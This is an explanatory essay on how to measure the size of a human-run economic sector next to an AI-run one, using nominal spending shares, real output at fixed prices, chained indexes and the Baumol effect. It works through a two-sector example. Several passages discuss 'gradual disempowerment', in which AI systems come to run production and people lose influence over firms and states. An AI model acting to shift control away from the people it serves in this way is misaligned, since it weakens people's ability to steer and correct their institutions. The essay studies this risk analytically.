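# Measuring the weight of a human-run sector: spending, real output, or control of resources

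## What a human-run sector is and what its weight is supposed to show

The human-run sector of an economy is the part in which people do the work and make the operating decisions. Today that is nearly the whole economy. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask about a future in which AI systems run most production and people still run the rest, such as courts, schools, care or live performance. The size of that human-run part would depend heavily on the measure. The same sector can account for 99% of all spending and 1% of all output, if output means quantities valued at an earlier year's prices.

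Computing has already gone through something similar. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. Yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. Spending alone would therefore suggest that computers were becoming less important.

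A sector's weight is its size relative to the whole economy, by a stated measure. Its influence is its ability to change what firms, states and other powerful actors do. People who ask about the weight of a human-run sector mostly want to know about its influence, but it is not obvious that any measure of weight is a good guide to influence.

### Work, ownership and decision

In a family bakery the same people knead the dough, own the oven and set the prices. Larger organisations separate these roles, and AI separates them further.

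Whether an organization is human-run or AI-run depends on who does the work and makes most of the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or collects the profit. A court is human-run because judges and clerks do the work and make the decisions, although the state owns the building. A private arbitration firm bought by an AI company would also be human-run if its arbitrators kept hearing and deciding the cases. A factory in which AI systems operate the machines, order the materials and set the prices belongs to the AI-run sector, even if pension funds own all its shares and every dollar of profit goes to people.

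The reverse combination, human staff under an AI manager, already exists on a small scale. The company Andon Labs has put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop, Andon Market. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop floor, according to Fortune (2026), though Andon Labs formally employs them. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a San Francisco store where Anthropic's model Claude dismissed a worker.

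| | Who does the work | Who owns the assets | Who makes the operating decisions | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | People | The state | People | Human-run |
| Automated factory | AI systems | People | AI systems | AI-run |
| AI-managed shop | People | People | An AI system | Neither |

The shop fits neither definition, so measuring the two sectors in practice would require a third, mixed group or a rule for splitting firms. The same problem arises within single jobs. In the Patel interview, Imas suggests that AI could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to pharmaceutical companies, while patients keep paying extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them. That sector overlaps with the human-run one, but its boundary depends on what buyers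 want. A clinic where AI makes all the decisions and a nurse holds the patient's hand is relational but not human-run. A court where the law protects the judge's job from automation is human-run even if both parties would have preferred a machine.

No official statistic makes these distinctions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) divides each industry's contribution to the economy into employees' compensation, taxes less subsidies, and operating surplus. That division roughly separates income from work and income from ownership, but it doesn't show who made the decisions, so Andon Market is counted like any other retailer.

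### The sector's share and the labour share

The nearest official figure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, across all sectors. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0% of output in US nonfarm business, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The labour share differs from the weight of the human-run sector. People still run nearly all American firms, so the human-run sector's share is close to 100%, while the labour share is 53%. The rest of the income goes to the owners of the buildings, machines and companies that people operate. The AI-run sector may also keep paying some human workers. Suppose the human-run sector earns 60% of national income and pays two-thirds of that in wages, while the AI-run sector pays a twentieth of its income to human technicians.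 The labour share is then 42%, compared with the human-run sector's 60%.

The official series also lacks data where this subject most needs it. BLS excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households from its business-sector output, which leaves out the courts, the public schools and much of the care and performing arts that people might keep for themselves. Not everyone accepts that the labour share has fallen. Imas told Patel that accounting rules have changed a good deal over the past few decades, and cited a paper by Atkinson that finds no decline when the accounting is held constant.

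A human-run sector could also have a large share of spending while most of that money goes to a few people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay on whether people will keep buying human work once machines can do everything, raises a similar possibility for the labour share. It might stay well above zero only because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums, while everyone else's wages shrink towards nothing as a fraction of the economy.

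### Value added, prices and quantities

A measure of a sector must avoid counting the same output twice. BEA gives the example of a kayak maker that sells kayaks for $100,000 and spends $60,000 on fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. Its value added is the remaining $40,000, which covers its one employee's pay, its taxes and its profit. The value added of all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP). This total also equals what BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* calls "the value of final goods and services produced" in the country. Subtracting purchased inputs matters here because the human-run and AI-run sectors will trade with each other. When a court pays an AI-run firm for transcripts, that money counts towards the AI-run sector's value added and not the court's.

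A sector's nominal share is its part of total spending or value added at the prices of the same year. Its real share is its part of total output when every year's quantities are valued at the prices of one fixed year. Statisticians usually convert nominal figures to real ones by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. If spending on haircuts and the deflator for haircuts both double, real output has not changed. Most official real figures use a chained index, which updates its price weights every period so that outdated prices do not distort growth rates. BEA warns that the resulting "chained dollars" do not add up across sectors outside the base period, so dividing one sector's chained dollars by the total does not give a true share. This is a reason to define the real share with a single year's prices.

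A relative price is the price of one thing in terms of another. If a concert ticket and a software subscription both cost $50, one ticket is worth one subscription. If the subscription drops to $5, the ticket is worth ten subscriptions, even though it still costs $50.

How buyers respond to such a change is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities bought changes when the relative price changes by 1%. If human-run services become 1% dearer relative to AI-run goods, buyers cut the quantity of human-run services, relative to AI-run goods, by σ%. Relative spending is relative price times relative quantity, so for small changes it moves by about

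(1 − σ)%.

With σ = 0.5, a 10% rise in a good's relative price lowers its relative quantity by about 5% and raises relative spending on it by about 5%. With σ = 2, the same rise lowers relative quantity by about 20% and relative spending by about 10%. So as a good becomes relatively scarce, its share of spending grows if σ is below 1, shrinks if σ is above 1, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

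### Why anyone wants the number

Much of the interest in the weight of a human-run sector comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which asks what keeps economies and states serving people tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that economies and states need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, office staff and soldiers has reason to educate them and avoid enraging them. A firm that sells to wage earners has to make things they want. If AI systems can do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the police, those reasons weaken, even if no one planned it.

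The best historical comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such governments can become more independent of their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. This supports the claim that institutions would drift if they stopped relying on people, but it is weaker evidence of how far. Even an oil state needs human soldiers and policemen, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't rely on people, so any estimate of the extent of the drift is an extrapolation.

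The version of the outcome that matters most for measurement is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their part in economic and political decisions shrinks. Wages might dwindle as a share of income while dividends or state payments keep households comfortable and GDP grows fast, so ordinary indicators of prosperity would not reveal the change. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to relative disempowerment, though. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

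Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for new economic metrics:

- the AI share of GDP, as a category separate from both labour and capital;
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make;
- the scale of AI spending that no person supervises;
- the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries.

They do not specify whether the AI share of GDP should use current or fixed prices, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, made a first attempt at such a figure for the United States. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories sit on an island that imports its electricity and human labour, and define "AI GDP" as the island's final products minus those imports. At current prices, AI GDP rose from about $42 billion in 2023 to about $251 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices, adjusted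 for quality, the 2025 figure is about $31 trillion. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value Korinek and McKelvey call uncertain, but even a far smaller adjustment would leave a wide gap between the two 2025 figures.

AI GDP counts value by where the computation happens, so it also differs from the output of an AI-run sector. It includes the value from an AI tool that a programmer directs all day, and people were running the companies that produced nearly all of the $251 billion. The second and third metrics on the list come closer to measuring who decides.

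Inferring influence from a share is a further step, which writers on the subject often take quickly. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes a scenario in which people "retain wage share (and thus influence)". Forethought likewise gives the concentration of influence over the future as a main reason to care about the labour share. Whether a large share of something brings influence depends on how the people who hold it would get a firm or a government to change course.

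People can exert influence in five main ways, most of which Kulveit and colleagues discuss. They can buy what they value and boycott what they object to. They can withhold work, by striking or by refusing jobs in an industry they think harmful, though this works only if they are hard to replace. They can fund the state and politics through taxes, donations and lobbying, and a government that depends on this money has to take some account of where it comes from. They can direct investment, and so decide which factories and data centres get built. Finally, they can withhold force, as when soldiers and police refuse orders, or use it by revolting. This list excludes voting because a vote counts the same whatever the size of the sector the voter works in. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's need for its citizens may do more than elections to keep it responsive, in which case the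 value of a vote depends partly on the other five.

### A two-sector example

A small made-up economy with a human-run sector, an AI-run sector and no mixed firms lets us compare the measures. Both sectors sell only to final buyers, so value added equals sales. The quality of a unit never changes.

In year 0 each sector makes 50 units, and every unit costs 1. In a later year the human-run sector still makes 50 units and the AI-run sector makes 5,000.

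| | Human-run output | AI-run output | Price of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 in both sectors |
| Later year | 50 | 5,000 | Not yet given |

The human-run figure stays flat because the number of people stays flat and an hour of teaching or court testimony still takes an hour. Forethought makes the same point about human labour in general, that there can be at most one worker per person, however many machines there are. The hundredfold growth outside the human-run sector is an arbitrary figure, and a larger one would only increase the contrast.

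The later year's prices are missing because the quantities alone do not determine them. The prices also depend on σ, which measures how readily buyers would give up an hour with a human teacher for more of what the machines make.

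## Share of spending

Calculating nominal shares, or shares of spending, from the quantities in the two-sector example also requires the later year's price of a human-run unit, measured in AI-run units.

### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did at its premiere, while a factory worker makes many times more in an hour than a century ago. The Baumol effect is the resulting rise in the relative price of goods whose productivity grows slowly.

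The effect works through wages. Suppose an hour of work produces either one chair or one violin lesson, and either job pays $20 an hour. Leaving aside materials and machines, a chair and a lesson both cost $20. Then better tools let a worker make ten chairs an hour. If chairs still sell for $20, a chair-maker brings in $200 an hour, and workshops competing for staff bid the wage up towards that. Violin teachers could leave for the workshops, so music schools have to pay about $200 as well. The lesson is unchanged, but it now costs as much as ten chairs.

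A higher relative price does not always raise a good's share of spending, because buyers may cut back. For example, a lesson might once have cost the same as a chair and now cost ten times as much. If families still buy one lesson for every chair, lessons rise from half of their spending on the two goods to ten elevenths. If they cut back to one lesson for every ten chairs, lessons stay at half.

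An economy with a large AI-run sector would lack part of this mechanism. The violin teacher's pay rose because the workshops wanted to hire violin teachers, and an AI-run sector hires few people. Human work could then become more expensive only if buyers competed for a limited number of human hours. Whether the Baumol effect protects human incomes therefore depends on what buyers will want.

### The share in the two-sector example

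Economists often describe buyers' wants with a constant elasticity of substitution σ. Call the quantity of human-run output H and the quantity of AI-run output A, and suppose buyers give the two equal weight, so that they value a unit of each equally when they have equal amounts. A buyer who gets more satisfaction from the last dollar spent on one good than from the last dollar spent on the other will shift money between them. When nobody wants to shift any more, the relative price equals the relative value of one more unit:

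price of H / price of A = (A/H)^(1/σ)

This is the definition of σ turned around: a 1% fall in relative quantity raises relative price by 1/σ%. Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by H/A gives

spending on H / spending on A = (A/H)^(1/σ) × (H/A) = (A/H)^((1−σ)/σ)

In the later year A/H is 5,000/50, or 100.

| σ | Cost of one human-run unit, in AI-run units | Human-run spending ÷ AI-run spending | Human-run nominal share |
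|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 9% |

The rows differ only in buyers' tastes. The quantities are the same in each, so the human-run sector always makes about 1% of output at year-0 prices. The last row also shows that a sector's share can shrink without making anyone poorer. With σ = 2, the human-run sector falls from half of all spending to an eleventh, but someone who sells one unit of its output can now buy ten AI-run units with the money instead of one.

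The result depends heavily on σ, and the evidence on it is thin. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets σ at 0.5 for substitution between work tasks. That value traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. The paper notes that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the conclusion reverses at 1. These estimates also measure substitution between tasks in production, not how readily a family would swap a human teacher for more of what machines make. Buyers have not yet faced that choice on a large scale.

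### How a mild taste for human work can dominate spending

A constant σ is a convenience. Phil Trammell's essay for Forethought uses a different description of buyers, in which they care much more about machine-made goods than about human work and human work ends up with nearly all the money anyway. Trammell writes K for the quantity of goods that capital produces on its own and L for the quantity of human labour, and gives a buyer's satisfaction, or utility, as

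u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility, and human work at most 1. Nobody needs human work to live well, and even the first small amount of it is worth only a tenth as much as the first small amount of machine-made goods.

Prices are proportional to marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. Marginal utility is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for labour. Spending on each is then proportional to quantity times marginal utility. With L fixed at 1, spending on labour stays at e^−1, or about 0.37, in units of utility.

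| K | Spending on machine-made goods (10Ke^−K) | Spending on labour (e^−1) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Labour's share is lowest, at 9%, when K is 1. Beyond that point, a 1% increase in machine-made goods lowers their price relative to labour by more than 1%, so their share of spending falls.

At K = 10, the machine-made goods provide almost exactly 10 units of utility and human work provides 0.63. Human work takes 99% of the spending but provides only about 6% of the utility, and losing all of it would do much less harm than losing the machine-made goods. Its price is high because buyers already have so many machine-made goods that one more adds next to nothing. A nominal share values all of a sector's output at the worth of its last unit, so it is a good guide to the benefit of slightly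 more human work but a very poor guide to the harm of losing the whole sector.

Labour is also a luxury for these buyers, meaning richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on it. Trammell imagines an economy with 5 units of K and 1 of L per person, where nearly everyone has a budget of 1. Someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human work. As a person's budget grows without limit, the fraction they spend on human work approaches about five sixths.

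### Why the share might fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect the future to look like this example, and concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. The main reason is that machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones.

An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same utility function to predict that songs would one day take all spending. People would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts and would tire of them, while a song would still need a singer. Today, songs and other performances take almost no spending. People invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and each invention raised the ceiling that the function fixes at 10. If AI systems can do research, they could keep raising that ceiling. Trammell's other example is Coca-Cola Original,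 whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Demand for soda grew enormously, but other companies kept inventing new sodas.

A 2023 study by the economist Hubmer, which Trammell discusses, provides more systematic evidence. It covers 362 categories of goods in recent US history. Capital goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spent more of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to make. Both trends should have raised the labour share, but it fell because new technology kept creating uses for capital. This is the best evidence in the essay, though it comes from a period when machines were replacing people at work and hardly anyone was choosing between a human and an equally capable machine.

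Besides new goods, another obstacle is what Trammell calls contest goods, whose value to a firm depends partly on how much its rivals spend. Advertising and legal services are examples. If everyone's advertising doubles, each firm still wants to outdo the others about as much as before, so the price of advertising falls by no more than half and its share of spending does not shrink. That would keep labour's share below 100% without pushing it to zero. If whoever has the most wins, as might be true of armies, the contest good's share can grow without limit. The share spent on lawsuits may instead shrink, because beyond some point extra lawyers add little to the strength of the evidence.

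Some buyers may also never get enough of what machines provide, even though most people would eventually prefer a concert ticket to another doubling of all the goods they own. Examples include a philanthropist who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist and can turn capital into happy artificial minds, someone buying extra years of life, and two billionaires competing to own the most capital. In principle, a single such buyer who accumulated wealth for long enough could drive capital's share of income to 100%. Whether this happens depends on who ends up with the money and how long they're allowed to keep reinvesting it.

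Time is the last obstacle. Watching a play uses up an evening, so the cost of a ticket includes whatever else the evening could have held. Trammell writes this as

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-made experiences and N is the quality of the alternatives. Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, the best choice of L is zero, and people would turn down the play even if it were free. In that case wages could fall to nothing as well as the labour share. The argument is strongest for performances, restaurants and guided walks. It has much less force for courts and childcare, because a verdict takes up little of most people's leisure and a childminder gives parents time back.

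### Richer buyers and reserved jobs

Imas defines the "relational sector" as goods that people value partly because a person provides them, and expects human work to keep a substantial share of spending. At any given time, richer households spend a larger share on such goods, so a society should do the same as it gets richer. Imas also thinks that concerts and sport are too narrow a test, because schools, care, hospitality, therapy and premium local services also have a human element and together already make up a large part of the economy. As machines take over the routine parts of those jobs, contact with a person becomes most of what the customer pays for.

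Trammell objects to the comparison between rich and poor. The rich have probably spent more on human service than their neighbours since the Dark Ages. Incomes have grown several hundredfold since then, but spending on human performers is still close to zero as a share of the total, because new products absorbed the money. If so, a billionaire's budget today may be a poor forecast of an ordinary budget in a much richer future. Imas replies that today's rich still tend to prefer what people make or do, even though they can choose from a huge variety of cheap manufactured goods that the medieval rich never had.

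The two forecasts are closer than this exchange suggests. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink and claims only that it will stay substantial, while Trammell is talking about the very long run. They disagree about how much of the money now going to teachers, nurses and therapists pays for a human presence, and how much pays for skills that no machine had. Current spending can't separate the two, since until very recently only people could do these jobs. That weakens Imas's argument from the present size of the relational sector. It also means that the tiny share of spending on performers is little evidence about nurses. Better evidence would be the price people still pay for a human tutor or therapist once an AI system does the job as well for almost nothing.

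Law can also protect human work when buyers' preferences would not. In a 2024 paper on the transition to AI that can do everything people can, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered jobs that a society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs can keep wages up after machines have taken over all other work. In the two-sector formula, this is because reserved work stays scarce while other output grows, so it takes a rising share of spending when σ is below 1.

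But the law would also have to close off substitutes. If only a human judge may give a verdict but an AI mediator can settle the dispute for a few cents, fewer people will go to court, and σ for judging may be well above 1. Reserving jobs also requires somebody with the power to keep the law in force. A large share of spending that rests on such a law is partly a result of people's influence, so treating it as an independent source of that influence would be circular.

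### The labour share in 2026 and 2030

The labour share can fall long before AI systems run many firms, so for now it is more informative about the progress of AI than the human-run sector's share is. Several versions of the labour share are in use, and their levels differ because they are calculated from different quantities.

BLS calculates workers' share by dividing the compensation of all workers in nonfarm business by that sector's output at current prices. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) records as 1.6% lower than a year before, or slightly less than one percentage point. Changes of a few tenths of a point deserve little attention because BLS revises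 its figures. In September, it had put the second quarter at 52.8%.

The other common version divides employees' wages and benefits by gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, including government. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of income. For the first quarter, Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives 51.0%, with 42.0% in wages and salaries and 9.0% in benefits. This version excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work, so a share below 50% does not mean that owners of capital receive more than workers.

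The recent lows also do not show that AI has reduced the share. Tariffs and sales taxes are part of the price of output but go to neither workers nor owners, so a surge in customs duties lowers the BLS share even if firms divide the rest as before. Haver Analytics, a data company, removes these taxes from the total. With data up to the first quarter of 2026, it concluded that the large decline many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind record profit margins mostly came before the AI boom.

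The Anthropic Institute's scenarios show how quickly this could change. Korinek and colleagues model an economy in which all income goes to either labour or capital, and labour starts with 60%. The size of the projected fall is informative, although the 60% isn't comparable with the 53.0% or the 49.6%. Labour's share falls in all three scenarios. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share drops to 45%. Unemployment reaches nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

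GDP in that scenario is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If GDP without AI is set at 100 and labour would have kept its 60% share, workers as a group receive 59.4 (45% of 132) instead of 60, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital and workers' total income barely changes. Workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. All other workers, including electricians and builders, earn 34% more, which is another instance of the Baumol effect, in occupations that AI has not reached.

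Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the electrician's 34%.

Their result is consistent with the two-sector example, even though both use σ = 0.5 and the human-run share in the example climbs to 99%. The example leaves the same 50 units in human hands throughout, whereas in their model AI keeps taking over tasks that people used to do. When AI takes over a task, the spending on it goes to the owners of the machines straight away and shrinks only later, as AI does the task more cheaply. With σ = 0.5, a task whose cost falls to a hundredth of its old level, relative to prices in general, still keeps a tenth of its old share of spending. So the labour share could fall for many years and recover afterwards, provided that some valuable work stays with people. A low labour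 share in 2030 would therefore be compatible with Trammell's 99%, and the share could rise much later even if people had lost most of their old jobs.

### Who pays, and whether they have to

Suppose the human-run sector reaches 99% of spending, all of its income goes to the people who work in it, a separate group owns the AI-run sector, and both groups have the same tastes. The people in the human-run sector then have 99% of all income, so they can buy 99% of everything, including about 4,950 of the 5,000 AI-run units. This purchasing power is what the nominal share measures best.

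In exchange, the owners of the AI-run sector get about half a unit of human service. They accept this poor bargain only because AI-run firms compete with one another. If the firms agreed to sell only 50 units, they would receive half of all spending under the formula, for a hundredth of the output. Companies with market power often limit supply this way, so the 99% figure depends as much on competition policy as on people's preference for human services such as live music. If the owners also had little use for human services, they could stop trading altogether.

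The share also doesn't show who the customers are. In this example, people in the human-run sector make 99% of all purchases, and 99% of what they spend goes to each other. Their trade among themselves is about 98% of the economy, while the owners' purchases from them are about 1%. If they boycotted the AI-run firms, those firms would lose nearly all their revenue, but if they refused to work for the owners, the owners would lose only half a unit of service. If a few people instead owned the theatres, clinics and private schools as well as the AI-run firms, the sector could still take 99% of spending, but most of the money would come from those few people, and performers and teachers would have to please them.

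The state is the main buyer of court services and public schooling. Nobody pays a market price for a criminal trial, so national accountants value it at what it costs to provide, which is mostly salaries. Doubling every judge's pay would therefore raise the courts' share of nominal spending even if they decided no more cases. A government can also stop private buyers from paying for a service by banning it or freezing its providers' accounts. A government funded by revenue from AI-run firms could pay judges and teachers very high salaries for decades without needing any of them, and their share of spending would stay high until the government decided to stop paying them.

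## Share of real output

A sector's real share values every quantity at the prices of one fixed year, and the choice of year can reverse the answer.

In the two-sector example, the human-run sector makes 50 units in both years, while the AI-run sector goes from 50 units to 5,000. With σ = 0.5, a human-run unit costs as much as one AI-run unit in year 0 and as much as 10,000 in the later year. The human-run share of the later year's output is therefore

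at year-0 prices: 50 / (50 + 5,000) = 1%

at the later year's prices: (50 × 10,000) / (50 × 10,000 + 5,000) = 99%

The second figure is identical to the later year's nominal share, since both use that year's prices.

The two answers start close together and separate as relative prices move. Human-run output is 50 units in every row of this table.

| AI-run output | Price of a human-run unit, in AI-run units | Human-run share at year-0 prices | Human-run share at the new prices |
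|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.21 | 48% | 52% |
| 100 | 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 500 | 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

A real share is usable in the first row, where the choice of prices matters little. By the last row, it depends so heavily on that choice that it has no single value.

The direction of change in the human-run share of real output depends less on the choice of prices than the level does. The share falls from 50% to 1% at year-0 prices, and from 99.99% to 99.0% at the later year's prices. It falls at any fixed set of prices because human-run output stayed constant while the rest of output grew. Over the same period, the nominal share rises from 50% to 99%, so human work can accurately be described as both a shrinking part of real output and a growing part of spending.

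The two levels, like the nominal share, don't measure how much buyers would lose without the sector. When σ = 0.5, buyers' satisfaction falls to zero if either kind of output disappears.

Computers have already produced a milder version of the problem. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, a Federal Reserve working paper on the US national accounts, calculated the share of American equipment investment in 1998 that went into information-processing equipment. It was 34% at 1998 prices, 48% at 1992 prices, and 85% at 1960 prices, when such equipment was extremely expensive.

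### How much the whole economy grew

The growth of the whole economy also depends on prices. With σ = 0.5, standard methods give four different growth figures for the same two years of the example.

| Method | Arithmetic | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Year-0 prices | 5,050 ÷ 100 | 50.5-fold |
| Later year's prices | 505,000 ÷ 500,050 | 1.01-fold |
| Two-period Fisher index | √(50.5 × 1.01) | 7.1-fold |
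| Continuously chained index | (100/101) ÷ (1/2) | 1.98-fold |

The first answer means that, at year 0's prices, the later year's output would have cost 50.5 times as much as year 0's. But at those prices, nobody would have bought 5,000 AI-run units alongside 50 human-run ones. Whelan makes the same objection to valuing the computers of 1998 at 1992 prices. They would have been worth an enormous amount, but the increase would not have happened without the fall in prices.

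The second answer uses the later year's prices. At those prices, year 0's output would cost 99% as much as the later year's. The 4,950 additional AI-run units are together worth less than half of one human-run unit, so they add little to total output.

The third is the geometric mean of the first two, a formula that the economist Irving Fisher popularised in 1922. Applied to one huge jump, it is only a compromise between two extremes. BEA applies it to neighbouring periods, between which prices change little, and multiplies the results together, which is called chaining. Adding a single intermediate year to the example, in which the AI-run sector makes 500 units, gives growth of 2.45-fold and then 1.35-fold, or 3.3-fold in total. With twenty equal annual steps, the total would fall to about 2-fold, and as the steps get shorter still it approaches 1.98-fold.

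The last figure follows from the rule that, over a short period, a chained index grows by the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* illustrates this with an economy where half of spending goes to computers and half to oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays constant, so the economy grows by 5%.

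In the two-sector example only AI-run output grows, but its share of spending shrinks as it does so. Write r for AI-run output divided by human-run output. With σ = 0.5, the AI-run share of spending is 1/(1 + r). An extra 1% of AI-run output therefore adds 0.5% to the economy at the start, when r is 1, and about 0.01% by the end, when r is 100. Accumulating all these small steps gives

ln(growth) = ∫ dr / [r(1 + r)] from r = 1 to r = 100 = ln(100/101) − ln(1/2)

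so growth is 200/101, or 1.98.

Buyers whose σ is constant would be as satisfied with 99 units of each good as with 50 human-run units and 5,000 AI-run ones, and 99 of each is 1.98 times what they had in year 0. Even unlimited AI-run output could not push the index past 2, because buyers would still have only 50 units of the human-run good. With 5,000 AI-run units, the index would grow tenfold if σ were 1 and about thirtyfold if it were 2.

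A hundredfold expansion of machine production could therefore appear in the official accounts as less than a doubling of real GDP. Explosive GDP growth might be a very late sign that AI systems had taken over most production.

Statisticians moved to chaining because growth measured at fixed prices depends on which year's prices are used. By Whelan's calculation, US real GDP grew 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Quantities tend to grow fastest for goods that become cheaper, and older prices give those goods more weight. BEA replaced its fixed-price measure of GDP with a chained one in 1996.

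Chaining removes the dependence on a base year. Economists sometimes measure real output instead as the number of units of some good that total output would buy at each year's prices. *Unbalanced Growth Slowdown* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2016) shows that this can change an economy's measured growth path as well as its measured size. In the paper's model, productivity grows at a constant rate with this measure but slows down with a chained index. In the two-sector example, GDP rises from 100 to 505,000 if the unit is the AI-run good, but falls from 100 to 50.5 if it is the human-run good.

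### Why chained quantities do not add up

Statisticians often express chained indexes in dollars. They take what each series was worth in a reference year and multiply it by that series' own growth. With year 0 as the reference year, the example gives

| | Year 0 | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run sector | 50 | 50 |
| AI-run sector | 50 | 5,000 |
| Whole economy, chained | 100 | 198 |

In the later year the two sectors sum to 5,050, but the whole economy is 198. Dividing each sector by the total would make the AI-run sector 2,525% of the economy and the human-run sector 25%. If the later year is the reference year instead, the error moves to year 0, where the human-run sector comes to 196% of the total. The error arises because the AI-run series shows its full hundredfold growth, while each further step of that growth has less weight in the total than the one before.

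The errors in real data are smaller but large enough to mislead. BEA builds equipment investment from 24 series. Whelan found that, with 1992 as the reference year, the series summed to 15% more than the official total in 1998 and 46% more in 1960. The ratio of information-processing equipment to the total, in chained dollars, rose from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998, and economists had cited the increase as evidence of a high-tech boom. Its share of money spent rose from 22% to 34% over the same period.

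Subtracting one chained figure from another fails for the same reason. US real GDP grew 3.8% a year over 1996–98. Subtracting chained computer output from chained GDP gives growth of 2.1% a year for everything else, but the correct figure is 3.2%. The subtraction therefore implies that computers added 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, when they added about 0.6.

Whelan recommends replacing the real share with two measures: nominal shares to show where an economy puts its resources, and contributions to growth to show which sector is behind the growth of the total. BEA publishes these contributions, which do add up. BEA also warns against taking shares from chained-dollar estimates and tells forecasters in its slides, "For shares, use current dollars." Moyer, Reinsdorf and Yuskavage, describing BEA's industry accounts, likewise use nominal value added for an industry's size relative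 to GDP and real value added for its contributions to growth.

In the example, following this advice gives the human-run sector a nominal share of 99% and a contribution to growth of zero. Those two numbers describe the economy better than any real share does, since buyers spend nearly all their money on human work and machines produce all of the increase in output. But neither number compares the quantities that the two sectors produce. That comparison still requires a share at fixed prices, with the price year stated next to it.

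### What happened to services

The best historical comparison is between services, where productivity has mostly grown slowly, and manufacturing, where it has grown fast. People ran both, so the comparison is evidence about slow and fast productivity growth, not about human-run and AI-run sectors.

Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* summarises US data from *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985), in which services' share of output had not grown at all. The number of students graduated, concerts attended and tons of rubbish removed had, if anything, fallen slightly relative to the number of watches, shoes and shovels made. Services' share of working time had meanwhile kept rising. According to other figures that Baumol cites, about three quarters of the US labour force worked in services or in handling information by 1980.

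Countries at different levels of income show a similar pattern. Using 1975 data on 34 countries, Irving Kravis, Alan Heston and Robert Summers reported in 1983 that richer countries did not devote a larger share of real output to services. Heston and Summers repeated the exercise in *Measuring Final Product Services for International Comparisons* (1992), using 1980 data on 60 countries. They valued every country's output first at its own prices and then at a common set of international prices, which serve the same purpose as a fixed year's prices in comparisons over time.

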